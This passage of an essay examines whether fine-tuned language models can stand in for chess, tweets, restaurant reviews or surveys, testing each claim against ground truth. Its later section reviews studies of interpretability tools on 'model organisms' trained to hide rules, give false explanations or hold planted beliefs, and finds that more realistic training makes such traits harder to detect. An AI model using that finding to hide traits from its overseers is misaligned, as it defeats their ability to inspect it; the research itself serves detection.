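Like QUEEN's rating of 2697, these ratings are on the Lichess scale and are rough, because each model played only four games against each of eight engines. Five of the engines were rated 2422 or higher, and a player rated 2071 should score only about 12 per cent against one rated 2422. Most of the information about GPT-5.6-Sol's strength therefore comes from its 12 games against the three weaker engines. The results on 1,000 positions of each kind are more precise, and they clearly show that the two stronger models usually find reasonable moves.

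The developers may have included a lot of chess in training, and outsiders can't find out whether they did, but this doesn't affect the test. The record of human play can serve as ground truth too, as it did for GPT-3.5. If Feldman and Bucchiarone meant that nobody can check a general model against any known ground truth, they were wrong.

These results validate only the models' chess. A rating of 2071 doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol's associations with prisoners match its training text, the views of any population or conditions in prisons. The same limit applies to the fine-tuned GPT-2, which can also write about prisoners and was tested only on chess. But someone who fine-tunes a model on chess descriptions may want nothing else from it, so a chess check covers most of its intended use, while it covers very little of a general model's.

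### The claim that survives

Nobody can validate a general model as a whole, because no record covers everything it might write. But researchers can check it on a particular subject if they choose one of the three targets and have a suitable record to compare it with. The same is true of a fine-tuned model, although outsiders who do the fine-tuning at least have the text they added.

A researcher could count the passages relevant to "The prisoner was" this week if the model is open, but only the developer could do so if it is closed. A survey could establish what a given population believes about prisoners, whichever model is being tested, but finding out what the people who wrote billions of web pages believe is as impractical as it was in 2020.

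## Whether success in chess justifies trust elsewhere

Feldman and Bucchiarone expected the steps they had used on chess to work on "other, less structured human data." They argued by analogy that because the method recovered known facts about chess, researchers can also believe its findings about social media, where they don't know the facts.

Scientists often trust a method beyond the cases where they have checked it. For example, a laboratory may check a new thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trust its readings in between. This is reasonable because a fault that affected those readings would probably also show up at one of the two ends. Similarly, success in chess justifies trusting the method on social media only if whatever might make it go wrong there would probably also have made it go wrong in chess.

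In *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models*, Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) justify their method by citing the chess study as evidence that fine-tuned language models write tweets "based on statistically valid patterns". They fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2 on American tweets containing "covid", "sars-cov-2" or "chinavirus", then ran each prompt 1,000 times and counted the answers. When the "covid" model completed "For the pandemic, we blame", 35 per cent of the answers were Trump and 13.5 per cent were China.

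### How tweets differ from chess descriptions

The analogy would hold only if the tweets resembled the chess descriptions in at least four ways: consistent text, a single population, fixed rules and enough data.

The chess descriptions followed a template, so they were consistent and easy to parse, whereas tweets contain slang, quotations and sarcasm. For some prompts, Feldman and colleagues took the first noun or adjective after the prompt as the answer, and for others they used a sentiment classifier to label each tweet positive or negative. Both methods can introduce errors that the chess experiment could not reveal. The wording of the prompt also matters more with tweets. "Dr. Fauci is a", about the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, produced nouns such as "hero" and "liar", while "Dr. Fauci is" also produced phrases such as "out of the spotlight".

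The chess games came from a single population of players, all trying to win under the same rules. Selecting tweets by keyword doesn't isolate a population in this way, because someone may write "chinavirus" to blame China or to object to the word, and a tweet with two of the keywords can belong to two of the datasets.

The rules of chess were the same in all 23,000 games, but opinions about masks changed within months, so a model fine-tuned on the whole period mixes old and new opinions. Feldman and colleagues tried to measure this change by comparing their three models with a GPT-2 model trained on text from before the pandemic. The older model wrote more positively about all six demographic groups. But it was also larger and had learned from web pages instead of tweets, so the result may only mean that people write more negatively on Twitter.

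Two of the tweet datasets may have been too small. There were 7,015,582 "covid" tweets, but only 25,768 for "sars-cov-2" and 14,950 for "chinavirus". In chess, 50,000 lines were not enough to teach the model how bishops move. A tweet isn't equivalent to a line about chess, so this doesn't prove that the two smaller datasets were inadequate. But in chess the falling rate of illegal moves showed when the model had enough text, and the tweet study had no similar measure.

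These differences mean that the method could fail on tweets for reasons that would never have affected the chess results, but they don't show that it does.

### A test on restaurant reviews

Restaurant reviews are a useful intermediate case. Like tweets, they are opinions that many people have written in their own words, but each Yelp review also has a rating of one to five stars. *Polling Latent Opinions* (Feldman, Foulds and colleagues, 2022) used these ratings as ground truth.

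Researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 50,000 reviews of American-style restaurants, each followed by its rating in a fixed format. They then generated 10,000 reviews with the prompt "review:" and discarded those that ran too long to reach a rating, which left 9,228. The shares of one- to five-star ratings had a correlation of 99.6 per cent with the real ones, compared with 47.86 per cent for the base model.

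The chess study had no such comparison with the base model, but this one isn't entirely fair. The base model received a different prompt, which asked for a typical Yelp review, and it sometimes gave ratings out of ten that the researchers had to convert. With only five ratings to compare, a correlation must exceed about 88 per cent to be statistically significant. The fine-tuned model's correlation clearly does, while the base model's is compatible with no relationship.

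The fine-tuned model matched the star ratings of real reviews better than it matched their text. The sentiment classifier labelled 75.1 per cent of the model's reviews positive, compared with 66.2 per cent of real ones. The discarded reviews can't fully explain this gap, because even if all 772 had been negative, the model's positive share would still have been 69.3 per cent.

### "No vegetarian options"

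The model did much worse when the researchers asked about something specific. In the sample that Feldman and colleagues tabulate, 75 reviews contain the phrase "no vegetarian options", and most are negative, with 45 giving one or two stars. But when they used the phrase as a prompt, the model produced mostly positive reviews, and four stars was the most common rating. The correlation with the real ratings was −63 per cent. The good overall match had hidden this mismatch, much as the piece shares in chess had hidden illegal moves.

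Feldman and colleagues suspect that the model inherited a preference for positive reviews from the base model. The preference persisted when they fine-tuned a model on equal numbers of reviews for each rating, so a surplus of good reviews in the fine-tuning text does not fully explain it. Alternatively, the model may have paid too little attention to the word "No". The researchers mention elsewhere in the paper that language models often ignore negation. Running the prompt again without "No" would help distinguish the two explanations.

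They solved the problem by training a separate model for each of the five star ratings. They prompted these models with phrases about vegetarian options and measured how many of the resulting reviews were positive. Across the five ratings, the balance of positive and negative reviews correlated at 99.97 per cent with the balance in real reviews.

This is a real improvement, but it answers an easier question. The original model had to work out what rating goes with "No vegetarian options". With separate models, the researchers supply the rating by choosing a model, and check only whether one-star reviews sound negative and five-star reviews sound positive. To get back to the original question, they would need Bayes' rule:

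P(rating | phrase) = P(phrase | rating) × P(rating) / P(phrase)

The five models could supply the first term on the right, the probability of the phrase at each rating, and Yelp's records supply the second. Feldman and colleagues did not make this calculation, so they have not shown that the separate models give the right ratings for the phrase.

The solution would also be hard to apply to tweets. The researchers noticed the error because they had real ratings for comparison, and corrected it by sorting the reviews by rating. Tweets have no ratings, so a similar error could go unnoticed, and there would be no obvious way to sort the tweets to correct it.

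### Removing the phrase from the training text

Researchers would most like to use such a model for questions the text barely covers. To test this use, Feldman and colleagues removed every review containing "vegetarian options" and retrained the separate models. They prompted the models with "no", "some", "several" and "many vegetarian options". For three-star reviews, they compared the share of positive answers with the share in the 97 real reviews that contained one of these phrases. They also drew small random samples from the 97 to show what a researcher with only a few reviews might conclude.

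| Source | Positive | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 real reviews | 40.25% | 0% |
| Model trained with the phrase | 40.71% | 1.89% |
| Model trained without the phrase | 37.58% | 3.88% |
| Samples of 26 real reviews | 39.38% | 9.16% |
| Samples of 8 real reviews | 39.87% | 20.01% |

The model without the phrase came within 3 percentage points of the true figure. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the model can be more reliable than a keyword search that finds few results, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

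The true figure is uncertain. The paper's counts of 40 positive and 57 negative reviews give 41.2 per cent, not 40.25. If the 97 reviews are a sample of what customers think, the margin of error is about 10 points, so any answer from a model between roughly 31 and 51 per cent would have been compatible with them.

The model may have been able to give the right answer without learning anything about vegetarian food. It was trained only on three-star reviews, and if about 40 per cent of all three-star reviews are positive, it could get the right answer regardless of the prompt. Feldman and colleagues don't report the result for an unrelated prompt, such as one about parking, which would have shown whether the prompt made a difference.

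They also removed only one phrase, so reviews that mention a "vegetarian menu" or a "veggie burger" stayed in the training text, and the model still had plenty of relevant material. Using it is a legitimate and useful ability, but it differs from answering a question when the text contains nothing relevant.

The comparison with small samples favours the model because it could generate 1,000 reviews. On average, the samples of real reviews were closer to the true figure than the model without the phrase. Their larger errors come from chance and would shrink with more reviews, but generating more text would not correct a bias in the model.

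### The missing check on the COVID-19 tweets

The 2021 study of tweets had no comparable check, as Feldman and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with real tweets or polls. Their one example with known facts is a map of the world's countries, which they made by asking GPT-3 to list each country's neighbours. It was roughly right for about 75 per cent of countries. But that result came from a different model, which they had not fine-tuned, and it concerned geography rather than opinions.

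The researchers could have checked at least two of their results. Among the 18.7 million tweets they had collected, they found 1,423 containing "Donald Trump is a" and 427 containing "Dr. Fauci is a". In the "covid" model's output, 33.1 per cent of statements about Fauci were positive, and a few hundred real tweets would be enough to test that figure to within about 5 percentage points. They found no tweets containing "For the pandemic, we blame", so the figure of 35 per cent for Trump would have needed a different test, such as a search for other ways of assigning blame.

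Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, supplied the missing comparison by testing fine-tuned models against a survey. They identified Republican and Democratic Twitter users by the politicians they followed, and fine-tuned a separate small GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets from each side. They then had both models complete sentences about 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden and labour unions, and measured the sentiment of the completions. The ground truth was a national survey from April 2020 in which supporters of both parties had rated the same people and groups.

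With the best prompt, the models identified which party liked a name more in 97.33 per cent of cases, or about 29 out of 30. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning on tweets can recover a difference in opinion. However, always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 21 of the names, and a simple search for tweets containing each name, with surnames used for people, was right for 28. The models' accuracy also ranged from 84.67 to 97.33 per cent depending on the prompt, and the researchers identified the best prompt only by comparing the results with the survey.

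About two-thirds of the tweets that the models generated with the best prompt were exact copies from the training text. Much of the models' success may therefore have come from copying, which would explain why a search did almost as well. Copying works for names that come up often, but not for questions that people on Twitter never discussed.

### Training on survey answers

Another approach is to fine-tune on surveys instead of inferring opinions from tweets. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP, which pairs 3,229 Pew Research Center questions for training with the answers of 22 groups of Americans. They fine-tuned four general models to predict what share of each group chose each answer.

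They then tested the models on two sets of questions left out of the training data. OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions described earlier, covers different topics. The other set came from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and real answers for the largest model, Llama-3-70B, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
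|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 46 per cent on OpinionQA. By their figures, the reduction relative to the best prompt for each model was 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and 34 to 42 per cent on the General Social Survey. The improvement also extended to groups left out of the training data. For one of the smaller models, fine-tuning closed 43.1 per cent of the gap between prompting and a fresh sample of people for these groups, and 46.7 per cent for the groups in the training data.

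Suh and colleagues offer a better argument for trusting a model on new questions than anything from chess, because they tested the step they want others to take, from questions with known answers to questions the model has not seen. That step is also much smaller than the one from chess to other subjects, since all the surveys asked Americans multiple-choice questions about public issues. Even so, more than half of the gap usually remained. They say they don't know why the models generalize or when they would fail to, and they did not test how well the models follow changes in opinion over time.

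Success on one political topic may not even carry over to another. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 questions and, without fine-tuning, had them predict each voter's answers to 14 others. On average, the models correctly predicted 67.2 per cent of answers about which party would best improve welfare, but only 23.3 per cent of answers about independence from or unification with China. The second question was harder because it had 11 possible answers, but a conventional statistical model trained on other voters in the survey got 56.1 per cent right, so the answers could be predicted much better than the language models managed.

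### Right answers from the wrong people

A simulation that matches the overall share of each answer to every question still may not produce a realistic population. Suppose half of voters support two policies and the other half oppose both. A simulation that tosses a coin for each answer will match the 50 per cent support for each policy, but half of its voters will support one policy and oppose the other, which no real voter does.

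In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) looked for this problem in six language models that answered 100 survey questions as imaginary Americans. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the simulated one with the most similar answers, and compared these distances with those between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as another sample of people would be, and higher scores are worse.

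On the World Values Survey, the language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer independently at the human rates, like the coin tosses in the example, scored 1.16. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the human totals for every question, the models' scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15. A simple statistical model that also accounted for correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04, but it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people they tested it on.

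These language models were not fine-tuned on the surveys, but fine-tuning may not solve the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which fine-tuned models also failed to reproduce the correlations between answers to the World Values Survey.

Predictions for individuals can be weak too. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly predicted 58.7 per cent of individual answers to the General Social Survey. Looking up an answer from the person's demographic group gave the correct answer 58.9 per cent of the time.

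### The same argument for interpretability tools

Researchers who study the inside of language models rely on a similar analogy. They want tools that can uncover a model's hidden goals or false beliefs, but for most models nobody knows what a tool should find. They therefore fine-tune a model to have a known peculiarity, check whether a tool can find it, and hope the tool will also work on other models. They call these fine-tuned models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of humans.

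In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models. Each model received a description with ten fields, such as a car's age and colour, and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

The researchers then gave another language model ten of a model's decisions and had it predict 90 more. In some trials, it also received the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

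| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each field pushes the model towards yes or no. It was the best of the tools, but it improved the predictions by only 4 to 6 percentage points. In the trials with false explanations, a simple program that considered only decision trees consistent with the ten examples did almost as well, at 78.5 per cent, without using any information from inside the model. The program had an advantage, because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

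Sparse autoencoders recovered much of the board from a chess model but gave no reliable benefit in Zhong and colleagues' test. Besides covering different subjects, the two tests also used different kinds of autoencoders. The chess autoencoders were trained on the model being tested, while Zhong and colleagues used ready-made ones for the original Gemma model. Those autoencoders may have had no feature for a rule that fine-tuning added later.

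Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that success on their benchmark would not guarantee success on harder tasks. They consider failure more informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find a complicated one in a large model. That is reasonable if the planted rule is easier to find in every way. But a tool designed for concepts that a model learns in pretraining could miss an artificial rule and still be useful for other purposes.

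### How the training method affects the result

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested whether it matters how researchers train a peculiarity into a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. They used up to seven training methods for each peculiarity and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

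Most of the methods were forms of ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model. In a more realistic version, the researchers added the new examples to one of the original training stages, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also made 96 more models by training each one on the outputs of a model that already had the peculiarity.

They then tried four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracle identified the peculiarity 41.1 per cent of the time in the trained models, but only 10.8 per cent of the time in those with the more realistic training and 16.3 per cent in models trained on another model's outputs. The other tools showed a similar though less consistent pattern.

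A tool can therefore do well on a model organism partly because ordinary fine-tuning has made the answer easy to find. No simple rule predicted how easy it would be. Szablewski and colleagues expected that mixing unrelated text into the training data would make a peculiarity harder to find, but in eight comparisons with the activation oracle, accuracy fell clearly in two, rose clearly in two and hardly changed in four. The ranking of the training methods also varied with the peculiarity, the tool and the base model.

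The result is a warning about tools that read activations. It doesn't directly affect studies that look only at a model's output, like those on Yelp and Twitter, since the models in each group behaved in much the same way. The chess models that researchers have probed have an advantage over model organisms, because they developed a representation of the board while learning to predict moves instead of having one planted in them. But almost every move depends on the board, so it is probably much more prominent in a chess model than any single opinion is in a model of tweets.

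### A hidden variable in ordinary text

Ideally, researchers would test their tools on text that looks like normal writing but has a hidden cause they already know. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to create such text. He had the language model Gemma 2 write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours in a circular order.

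Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the documents alone and tested whether a probe could read the hidden state from its activations. For comparison, he calculated how well an ideal reader could do with full knowledge of Gemma's probabilities and the rules of the ring. After each token, this reader updates its belief that the counter is in state j:

new belief in j ∝ P(token | state j) × sum over all i of (old belief in i × P(move from i to j))

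The ideal reader identified the state 76.2 per cent of the time and the probe 57.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The small model had therefore learned a good deal about a variable it was never explicitly given. But a second model, trained on text in which the counter could jump to any square, reached about 52 per cent on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognizing the eight directions, and only a small part from the model having learned how the ring worked.

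The experiment also shows how a convincing plot can mislead. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states, and the plotted averages formed a ring in the right order. But just after a change of state, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Averaging therefore pulls neighbouring states together and can produce a ring even if the model has not arranged the states in one.

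When he used only tokens from before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the plot, but a more careful search found a weaker one. Of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight states around a ring, the true order fitted the activations best. For the two comparison models, it fitted no better than average. Feldman and Bucchiarone did not run comparable checks on their chessboard map.

Jerpelea's text is closer to social media than chess is, and it still has an exact ground truth. But he tested only one kind of hidden variable in one small model, and he did not edit the activations to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Real opinions also don't move around a ring according to known probabilities.

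### Evidence from the new domain

Before researchers trust a model's account of how Americans changed their minds about masks, they need to test it on opinions of that kind. They must first decide whether they want to track the opinions expressed in tweets or those Americans hold. They could check the model against tweets by reading a random sample from each month and recording the opinions by hand, but they would need polls from the same months to check it against what Americans thought.

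One successful comparison would not be enough, as the vegetarian prompt shows. A better test would use many questions, drawn at random from the kind researchers want to ask, with the prompts fixed in advance. If the model answered 20 such questions and passed on every one, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 14 per cent of similar questions. Chess questions can't count towards the 20 because they don't come from the same set.

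The questions should include negative wordings and cover particular groups of people as well as overall totals. Researchers who want to simulate individuals also have to compare combinations of answers. The model should do better than a keyword search or a lookup by demographic group, or there is little reason to use it.

A model's answers are hardest to check on topics that people rarely discuss, because there is little to compare them with. Researchers can imitate this by choosing a common topic and removing every post about it, including posts that discuss it in other words, before they train the model. They can then check its answers against the thousands of posts they removed. Interpretability tools need a similar test on several models that acquired the same known behaviour in different ways.

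Even a thorough test covers only questions like the ones in it. If a new vaccine appeared after the model's training text was collected, success on questions about masks would be only weak evidence that the model's answers about the vaccine were right, and researchers would have to ask people again.
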